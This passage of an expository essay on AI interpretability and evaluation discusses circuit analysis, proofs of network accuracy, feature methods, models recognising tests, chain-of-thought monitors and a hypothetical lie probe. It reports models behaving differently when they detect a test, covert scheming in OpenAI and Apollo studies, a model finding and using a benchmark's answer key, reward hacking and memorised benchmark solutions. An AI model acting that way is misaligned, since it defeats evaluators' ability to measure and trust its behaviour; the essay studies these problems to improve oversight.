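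Some of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, where a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with right answers that were equally close. The gap shrank in several other tasks, but some of it remained in every comparison they report for the indirect-object task. In a task about documenting Python code, one circuit had no such gap, reproducing 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers.

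They then looked for what the original circuit had left out. Restoring 63 outputs from particular heads and positions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

One influence missing from the three-step account is the object in the sentence, which can affect which name the circuit chooses. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object word, for example swapping "bone" for "snack". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases.

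An explanation that doesn't account for the model's errors is a poor guide to new cases. When the model is right, its answers match those of any method that solves the task, including methods it doesn't use. Its errors show where it departs from the ideal method. An influence that rarely changes the answer in the sentences researchers studied, such as the choice of object, could matter much more in other kinds of sentences.

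The safety team has not tested its explanation this way, because the probe has no errors on record. The team could produce some by testing the probe on harder lies, or by raising the threshold until it misses a few. If the probe tracks belief, the misses should occur mainly where the model's knowledge of the truth is weak. If they occur mainly where the model hedges, the probe may be responding to confident wording.

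### How the analyst's choices affect the circuit

To find a circuit automatically, a researcher has to decide how to replace activations, how to score the result and how many connections to keep. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how much these decisions matter. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would document the same system the same way.

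The August 2026 study varied seven choices for GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, using only settings from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether early, middle or late layers dominated. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two different combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined connections.

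The 73.2% overstates the disagreement about how the model works, because some statements differed only in the size of the circuit. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers dominated, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore finds real structure, but not consistently enough for an analyst to rely on a single circuit. An expert might also reject some of the published settings as worse than others. The study covers one small model and one task, so disagreement could be greater or smaller elsewhere.

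This variety would matter less if researchers could recognise the best circuit. They usually choose by faithfulness, which measures how little the model's output changes when they replace everything outside the circuit. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues, a group that largely overlaps with the one that studied errors, tested this score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

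Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, which change the inputs that parts of the circuit receive from outside it, and so change what those parts compute. A circuit can score well because it performs well on these artificial inputs, even if it describes the intact model less accurately than a lower-scoring circuit. Restoring some of the original inputs reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored higher.

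The score is still useful, because choosing at random would go wrong about half the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because faithfulness in this study compared whole probability distributions, while the test on new prompts counted matching answers. Wrong choices varied greatly in how much they reduced agreement. Among hand-edited circuits for one task, comparing numbers, the average loss was 1.2 percentage points when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, but 25.5 points when they replaced it with zeros. A better search method would not help with these cases, because it would still look for the circuit with the best faithfulness score, which is the one that does worse on new prompts.

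### Two accounts of the same small network

Some researchers study networks small enough to analyse almost completely. One task they train these networks on is combining permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and doing two in a row gives another permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine any two has only 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. The permutations form a mathematical group, and researchers have trained networks on other groups too.

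In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued from four lines of evidence that such networks turn the two input elements of the group into matrices, multiply them and convert the product back into an element. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded instead that it works with cosets, which are blocks of related elements, such as all the permutations that move the first object to third place. In their account, the blocks that contain the two inputs narrow down the possible answers.

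Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, a structure both earlier groups had missed. For permutations of five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange just as the permutations rearrange the objects. The network does use matrices, but they act by permuting a finite set, which connects the two accounts.

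The new account also implies a symmetry. Given inputs x and y, the network's score for a possible answer z depends almost entirely on

x⁻¹ z y⁻¹,

where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This expression leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. If the symmetry held perfectly, a network that was right about one pair of inputs would be right about all 14,400. We could then trust it on 14,399 unchecked cases because we knew how it worked. Real networks follow the symmetry only approximately, so we need to know how much the deviations matter.

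### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to answer this. They use an explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. The proof is compact if it takes less computation than trying every input. For the permutation networks, the method works roughly as follows:

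1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds its closest rival's in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the right answer would still win in the worst case.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If no real score can differ from its idealised value by more than 2, the right answer would still lead by 1 even if it lost 2 points and a rival gained 2. If the scores could differ by 3, a rival might win, so the proof could not count that input.

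A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee but cannot lead to a false one, because the proof allows for every difference between the explanation and the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend such proofs for assessing explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small networks that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The table gives the average results for three kinds of proof.

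| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | No explanation | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check still fewer cases | Also that attention grows steadily with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

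The proof in the middle row uses a mathematical property of attention to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The last proof treats all sufficiently small numbers alike and assumes the worst case for them. It needs about one-sixteenth as much computation as the middle proof, but the guarantee drops by another 25 percentage points. The networks are just as accurate as before, and the guarantee is lower because the explanation leaves more out.

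For the permutations of five objects, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate. The proofs took a third of the time needed to try every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which suggests that those explanations were incomplete, although someone might find a better way to turn them into proofs. For the remaining networks, the new explanation may be wrong, or right but too imprecise.

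These proofs are the clearest case of an explanation covering inputs that nobody has tried. But they have worked only on very small networks, mainly because they must allow for the worst case. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained parts, and each can raise or lower a score by 0.1. If the parts act independently, their effects will mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 1. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction and shifting it by 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of their network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

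Larger networks have many more parts whose errors could add up in this way. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel out. They suggest replacing proofs about the worst case with estimates for typical cases, which would provide less certainty.

A proof also needs a precise list of inputs and a definition of the right answer. The guarantee for four numbers does not apply to five. For the invented lie probe, nobody can list every way a model might falsely deny knowing something, or write a formula that identifies which denials are lies, so the team could not state what it would have to prove.

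### Features that depend on the data

In large language models, researchers have mostly looked for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts. Many came to believe that a typical neuron, one of the network's individual units, responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so they turned to sparse autoencoders to find features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features. It has more features than the model has activations at that point, but uses only a few of them for any one piece of text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and decide what it stands for.

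An autoencoder learns whichever features best reconstruct the activations it receives, so its features depend on the text used to train it. A model's activations on web pages may differ from those in a conversation. The refusal feature that failed to carry over from chats to web pages, described by Kissane and colleagues in 2024 and cited by Lee and colleagues, came from an autoencoder. If the team explained its probe using features from ordinary chats, it would have to check that those features kept their meaning in tests for dangerous knowledge.

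The features found also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger autoencoder were missing from the smaller one. Features from the larger autoencoder also broke down into combinations of simpler features. So even if the team found a single feature for "this statement is untrue", a different autoencoder might split it into several, only some of which are active in false denials.

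Features can still be useful even if they aren't the model's basic units. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on computer code. Its developers improved a model's performance on tasks that required regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by strengthening features related to them.

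## Behavioural tests and the assumption that models act the same in use

A behavioural test records only what a model did. People who rely on it usually assume, without saying so, that the model acted from dispositions it will also have in use. If a model never takes a chance to cheat in a test, the natural explanation is that it isn't inclined to cheat, but it may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. Both explanations fit the result, but if the second is right, the model might cheat in use.

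For the rival explanation to be right, the model must recognise the test and behave differently because of it, whether or not it says it thinks it is being tested. The evidence about recognising, saying and acting comes from different experiments, and strong evidence for one may not establish the others.

### Recognising a test

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They gave each model the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company, with tasks it could quietly do badly, such as writing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Two of the models often refused the work openly, and in those runs they had no chance to sabotage it.

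To check whether the simulation looked real, the researchers collected logs of their own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They summarised the task in each log and ran it again in the simulation. Then they showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

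On the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could still tell the simulated transcripts from real ones, and they often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive. A better simulation can remove clues in the environment, such as implausible output from a software tool, but not clues in the task itself. So the realism check failed on the scenarios that the safety result came from, though it succeeded on ordinary coding. Souly and colleagues argue that clues in the task do no harm if the same tasks come up in use, because the model would suspect a test there too. But they also say that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the tasks that matter most. The invented safety team has the same problem with clues in the task, since a question about purifying a toxin looks like a test no matter who asks it.

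In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Some of this performance may reflect differences in subject matter, because the tests included many short quiz questions and the real transcripts many coding sessions. Souly and colleagues held the tasks fixed in their comparison, which may be why their models did so much worse.

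*EvalDetectBench* also gives a reason to doubt that comparison. When six models rated real transcripts from all six, every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most realistic. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. In the earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real transcripts, while each judge wrote the simulated ones it rated, so differences in style could have raised or lowered the 62%.

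These experiments measure how well models can recognise a test when asked directly. A model that answers honestly and still fails is unlikely to notice a test unprompted. However, a model may be able to recognise tests when asked, yet never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* looks in the activations of six open models for signs that they recognise an evaluation. The researchers built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of every model, this direction separated MASK prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. These figures overstate how well the direction works, because they come from the best layers, and at several others the AUROC fell below 0.5. The random directions mentioned earlier did much worse, but the researchers'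 direction may still respond to the style or subject of MASK prompts.

### Saying so

Models say they might be in a test much less often than they can recognise one. In the sabotage scenarios, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Mentioning a test is weak evidence that a model believes it is in one, since models often raised the possibility and then acted as if the situation were real.

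The six open models mentioned tests even less. Another model graded their answers to MASK prompts for signs of test awareness, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The grades were almost unrelated to the scores from the activations, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. But the correlation could not have been high when so few answers mentioned a test. Even if the direction had ranked all of those answers first, the correlation could have reached only about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often, in 6.1% of its answers, and about 0.07 for the model that did so least. The result still supports the practical warning that evaluators should not treat silence as evidence that a model has failed to recognise a test.

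### Acting on it

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for the difference that matters to the user:

ED = P(test) − P(use),

where P is the rate of some behaviour. Suppose a model deceives in 5% of test cases, and its developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

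A score averaged over test-like and ordinary situations provably cannot reveal how much a model's behaviour differs between the two. One model might behave well in every test and never in use, while another behaves well half the time in both. With equal numbers of each kind of case, both score 50%. An ordinary benchmark provides even less information, because all its cases are tests and it doesn't measure behaviour in use at all.

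The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes mainly from experiments that manipulate this recognition. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to pursue hidden aims through covert actions. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the trained models also showed more awareness of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

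Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the improvement was at least partly due to awareness of tests. The experiments are good evidence that awareness lowers the measured rate of covert actions, but they don't show how much of the improvement it explains. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the model's reasoning about being tested both before and after the training and compare the two rates. If covert actions still fell sharply, most of the improvement would be real. Even then, the test would differ from real use in many other ways.

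Awareness of being tested can also distort measures of ability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the form of some questions in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, that they came from a benchmark. The model said so, then found and used the answer key.

Some claims depend more than others on the assumption that models act the same in use. A model that deceives someone in a test is certainly able to deceive. But if it might act differently in use, an estimate of how often it will deceive there is less certain, and a claim that it will do so less often than some limit may be false. For some tests, such as an elaborate invented emergency, nobody can construct an ordinary counterpart. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim about use undetermined.

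### What a record of behaviour cannot single out

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about models whose behaviour can depend on cues of being tested. It has three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on cues that are more common in tests.
3. Two hypotheses about the model imply the same behaviour in all those interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

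The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluators do, which cues are present and how the model responds. Both hypotheses imply the same responses in the tests, so they give every possible record the same probability. A longer record therefore can't help evaluators choose between them, just as more lies about the world could not help the invented team.

The conclusion follows directly from the third assumption, even without any cues. Cues make that assumption realistic because they give a model a simple way to behave differently outside tests. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. All three behave safely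 in every test. Testing them on more layouts with guardrails would not tell them apart, but a single layout without guardrails might.

The theorem doesn't make the hypotheses equally probable, because evidence about how developers trained a model or what it computes may still favour one of them. Tests are also still useful because they can catch a model misbehaving.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and use:

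V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of action between tests and use, and I is the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. I is measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), and cues that always revealed whether the model was in a test would carry ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the observations carry 0.02 nats, no behaviour can be more than 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules out any difference.

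This gives evaluators a reason to make tests realistic even if they don't know the model's motives. But the observations include the task itself, so the limit can be useful for ordinary coding tasks that come up both in tests and in use, but much less useful for sabotage scenarios that a model would hardly ever meet at work.

### Predictions that become possible with more assumptions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks what we can predict if we assume more about the agent. It assumes that the agent acts on a model of how the world works, chooses whatever it expects to score best on a known goal, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where we observed it.

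In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and a patient's blood pressure may affect which one works. In the observed population, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and B works for all of these patients while A works for half of them. The AI will now treat people who all take a second drug that gives them that blood pressure. The problem is to predict which treatment it will choose.

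The 40% contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage. For the other 60%, nobody has observed what happens at the new blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything from A always working and B never to the reverse. B's overall advantage, as the AI sees it, can therefore lie anywhere from

0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Since the range includes zero, we can't predict the choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the observations and lead to opposite choices. But if 90% of the observed patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55. That is entirely above zero, so we could predict that the AI would choose B in a setting where nobody had watched it.

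The predictions depend on knowing what will change. If we know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the theory cannot rule out any choice. Observing the AI in several settings narrows the range of possible choices, as does knowing more about which causes affect which outcomes. But if the AI may be pursuing a goal unrelated to the one we measured, its past behaviour again does not let us rule out any choice.

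Santos-Grueiro therefore doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues. A record of behaviour can support predictions about new settings when we add assumptions about why the agent behaves as it does. The assumption about goals is the hardest to accept for a model that may be behaving well because it recognises a test, and behavioural tests alone can't establish that assumption.

### When coding scores stopped measuring coding skill

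A test can also mislead when the model has no aims of its own. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests that it can't see check the repair. Companies quoted the results as a measure of programming skill. Human reviewers had checked every problem, but the page *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% had errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed.

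OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates why the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs that used another name.

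OpenAI also found that models from three companies had seen some of the problems in training. Given a few hints, or just a problem's identification number, the models could reproduce details of the original fix. One OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that the tests required but the problem description left out. It apparently knew about the option from the software's release notes.

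Bad tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while memory raises them by supplying requirements that a programmer could not have known. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a skilled programmer with no inside knowledge might score no higher than about 84%. As scores approach that level, further gains are increasingly likely to come from memory, though large early improvements could still have reflected skill. OpenAI did not estimate how much memory had raised any model's score, and its 59.4% figure applies only to problems selected for being hard.

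OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the problems were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

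None of these faults showed in the scores. The company found them by asking why models failed particular problems and how they solved others.

### When a monitor succeeds and nobody knows why

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor that reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor's success does not prove that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

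Researchers gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions along with a statement that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the statement but switched to the expert's answer with it. A monitor asked to identify such switches in a balanced set of 22 cases got all 22 right. The researchers also tried seven ways of finding a small part of the network responsible for the switch, mostly by copying in activations from runs without the statement, but none succeeded. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed the part responsible.

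The monitor has a perfect record but no explanation in terms of the model's mechanism. Its success can be explained simply, without involving the reasoning. The monitor had the correct answer, and a rule based only on the model's final answer would also have got all 22 right. In use, often nobody knows the correct answer. The monitor would then have to rely on the written reasoning, and its record doesn't show how well it would do so.

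In a second experiment, researchers had evidence about the mechanism, but monitoring was still unreliable. The model looked for security flaws in code, and the researchers found a direction in its activations associated with naming a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so it probably had some influence on the answer. Three monitoring models, which saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses exactly right. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The weak point was the monitors, and more faithful reasoning might not have helped them.

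A developer who only needs to catch cases like those already tested can use a monitor without showing that the model's written reasoning is faithful. Faithfulness matters more for new kinds of cases, because it would be a reason to expect the reasoning to keep revealing what the monitor looks for. Li, Ma and colleagues propose that researchers list each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. On their evidence, a university could use the first monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar questions, but it could not show students the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

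## Deciding how far to trust the evaluation

The safety team has to decide what it may conclude from a low score when the model says it does not know how to purify the toxin. A general verdict that the lie probe works would not settle this, because each link in the explanation may hold for some answers and fail for others. The team can proceed in four steps:

1. Sort the unchecked cases by which links it knows to hold in them.
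2. Extend trust only to cases where every link has passed a test or has independent support.
3. Word the claim to cover those cases and no others.
4. Name in advance the observations that would make it withdraw the claim.

### The procedure applied to the lie probe

Suppose the team has run its test, and the probe flagged 38 of the 40 false denials of harmless knowledge and one of the 40 honest denials. With two misses in 40, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 15%. It can now sort the answers it might use the probe on.

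| Kind of answer | State of the four links | What a low score is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Further lies about the world | The 300 checked lies cover them all | The probe misses at most about 1% of such lies |
| Short denials of harmless facts | The 40 false denials cover them all | The probe misses at most about 15% of false ones |
| Denials inside long answers | Honest text may dilute the score | Little, until the team scores the denial separately |
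| Denials of dangerous knowledge | The model may refuse without consulting what it knows | Unknown |
| True but misleading answers | The model states nothing it represents as false | Nothing |
| Answers from the next model | The probe does not fit the new activations | Nothing, until the team fits and tests a new probe |

The toxin belongs in the fourth row. The model's denials about it may look just like its denials about harmless facts, but some may be stock refusals. Questions about harmless facts don't trigger refusals, so the 40 denials can't show whether the probe works on refusals. The team could test a closer case by using mild hazards that the model discusses freely in other settings. For example, the model might warn a parent which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, but deny knowing this when someone asks how to make the gas. If the probe flags these denials,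 the first link holds in at least some refusals.

The link between a property and a direction can also be supported by evidence that doesn't come from the probe's own verdicts. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a direction by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To find out whether it stood for cheating or for some quirk of those examples, they looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that secretly hid information it would need later. These passages have little in common with the coding examples except the idea of gaming a measure, which supports the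 link between the direction and cheating. But all of this text is about cheating, so the direction may respond to the topic rather than the act. A good further test would be to run the probe on honest agents that are reading about cheating.

Once the team has sorted the cases, it can word its claim. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that safety claims take the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where an outside verifier can decide whether Φ holds on cases of its own. The team's original proposal, to believe the model whenever the score stays below the threshold, specifies no context. The evidence supports the claim that, for this version of the model, the probe catches at least 85% of false denials of harmless facts in short answers, but the team can't yet make such a claim about toxins.

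Finally, the team should decide what would count against the claim. It could test the probe on 20 new false denials every month and withdraw the claim if the probe misses four or more. If the probe misses 5% of false denials, as the explanation predicts, the team would withdraw the claim in fewer than 2% of months. If the probe tracks wording instead, it would almost certainly miss at least four. The team should also withdraw the claim if a simple word search does as well as the probe, or if the company retrains the model. If the team later extends the claim to toxins, it should withdraw that extension if testers get the purification method out of the model after a denial that the probe scored low.

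### Labelling 59 cases instead

If the team can label cases of the new kind, it doesn't need an explanation. A probe that misses 5% of false denials has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of catching 59 in a row. So if the team draws 59 false denials at random and the probe catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. This holds even if nobody has thought of the true explanation for why the probe works.

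By comparison, after the probe passed one discriminating test, the team's estimate of the chance that it would flag a false denial rose to only about 83%, and much of the remaining doubt came from "something else". The 59 labels therefore give a much better guarantee, but only for cases from the same source, while the explanation gives a weaker reason to trust the probe on a wider range of cases.

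A perfect score on 59 cases is also hard to achieve. The team's explanation predicts that the probe catches 95% of false denials, so even if the explanation is right, the probe will probably miss about three of the 59. Even a probe that misses only 2% has a 30% chance of a perfect score. To allow one miss and keep the same guarantee, the team needs 93 cases.

Labels are available when somebody can find out the truth without using the probe. For denials, this includes facts that the model states freely in other settings and secrets that the team has trained into a copy of it. Testing an explanation requires access to the activations, researchers who can build the right controls, and usually some labelled cases as well. For a single kind of case, labelling probably takes less work. If an expert needs two hours to establish what the model knows about one fact, 59 labels take 118 hours, which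 is less than most interpretability projects take. But for twelve kinds of denial, the team would need 708 labels and 1,416 hours, and would have to start again with the next model. If one mechanism produces all twelve, a few labels of each kind might be enough to check that its links hold.

Labels also seem to be more useful than understanding the model for building detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons as detectors of harmful text by looking at what activated them and what they contributed to the model's output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

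Even when the team can get labels, an explanation helps it choose which cases to label. Suppose 2% of the denials in its collection are stock refusals, and the probe misses every one. A random sample of 59 denials has a 30% chance of containing no stock refusals, so the probe could get a perfect score. In the toxin tests, however, most denials might be stock refusals. Someone who had written down the first link would know to look for them, and ten labelled examples would reveal the problem. The team would still need a random sample to estimate the overall miss rate, because those ten were chosen deliberately.

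### When the explanation has to stand alone

Some questions may have no labels at all. If nobody can establish whether the model knows how to purify the toxin, the team has only its explanation of why the evaluation works and whatever evidence it has gathered on other denials.

How much this is worth depends on what the team does with the score. Suppose the team thinks before running the probe that a denial is as likely to be false as true. As in the test, the probe stays silent on 97.5% of honest denials. If it misses a share m of false ones, the chance that a denial with a low score is false is

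m / (m + 0.975).

With an 83% chance of catching a false denial, m is 0.17 and the result is about 15%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If believing a false denial would do 100 times as much harm as doubting a true one, the team should believe the model only if m is below about 0.01. To show this by labelling, the team would need the evaluation to catch every one of about 300 toxin denials known to be false, but it can't get those labels.

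An alarm is more useful than a low score. Under the same assumptions, a denial that sets off the alarm has a 97% chance of being false. Even if honest denials about the toxin set it off 20% of the time, that chance would still be 81%. The team can therefore use alarms to decide which denials to investigate, though a low score isn't a reason to believe the model. Alarms would fail to help with that decision only if the probe responded equally to true and false denials, as it would if it detected a reason to lie in the prompt.

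The team can also check whether other methods reach the same conclusion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This training rewards descriptions for helping the reconstruction but doesn't directly reward them for being true. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Nobody had labels for such unspoken beliefs, so the researchers checked these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

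Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Lipton mentions that Apollo spacecraft carried three identical computers and, when one disagreed, followed the other two. This protects against a fault in one computer, but not against an error in the program they all run. Similarly, a probe and a translation tool that both depend on the activations could both be wrong if the model doesn't retrieve its knowledge before refusing. Varying the prompt to see whether the model reveals the knowledge in other responses would be a more independent check.

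### Whether past failures count against present explanations

So many explanations of probes have failed that the team might expect its own to fail too. This is a version of the pessimistic meta-induction, the argument that current scientific theories are probably false because so many past ones were. Lipton rejects that argument.

Part of Lipton's reply is that successive theories of the same thing contradict one another. If the planets move in ellipses, as Kepler said, then earlier astronomers who thought they moved in circles must have been wrong. They would have been wrong whether or not Kepler was right, so their mistakes are not evidence against him. Lipton's other main point is that data and methods improve.

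The point about contradiction helps less with probes. Burns and colleagues explained one probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explained another, and the team is explaining a third. All three explanations could have been true at once, so the third being right would not lead us to expect the first two to fail. Their failures are more like several false statements from the same person, which Lipton accepts as a reason for distrust. If the team, like the earlier researchers, infers what its probe detects from how it built the training data, those failures are evidence against its explanation. That evidence is weaker if the team has tested its explanation against rival explanations that would have exposed the earlier mistakes.

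Lipton's reply works better for theories about the same network. For years, many researchers believed in superposition, the theory that a network short of neurons uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts. A standard example was the image classifier InceptionV1, where researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation there. On this account, the causes were ordinary flaws in the network's design, and weak tools made the neurons look even less coherent. With a better design and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. A pessimist could count superposition as another failed explanation. But if Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 is right, the earlier one had to be wrong, and better tools helped to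 correct it. Cammarata presents the broader view of neural networks as a working hypothesis, so it could also turn out to be wrong.

Methods for testing probes have improved. Researchers now compare probes with random directions, match the wording of lies and honest answers, and test models that hold secrets, so the team could avoid many of the mistakes of 2022. But AI companies keep replacing their models, whereas the planets stayed the same while astronomers improved their theories. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An explanation that is right about one model could therefore be wrong about the next.

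Lipton himself warns against simple extrapolation when we know that something is changing. He observes that every minute of his life so far had been followed by another, but that this was no reason to think he was immortal. For AI, his warning applies equally to projecting past failures onto new explanations and to projecting past successes onto new models.

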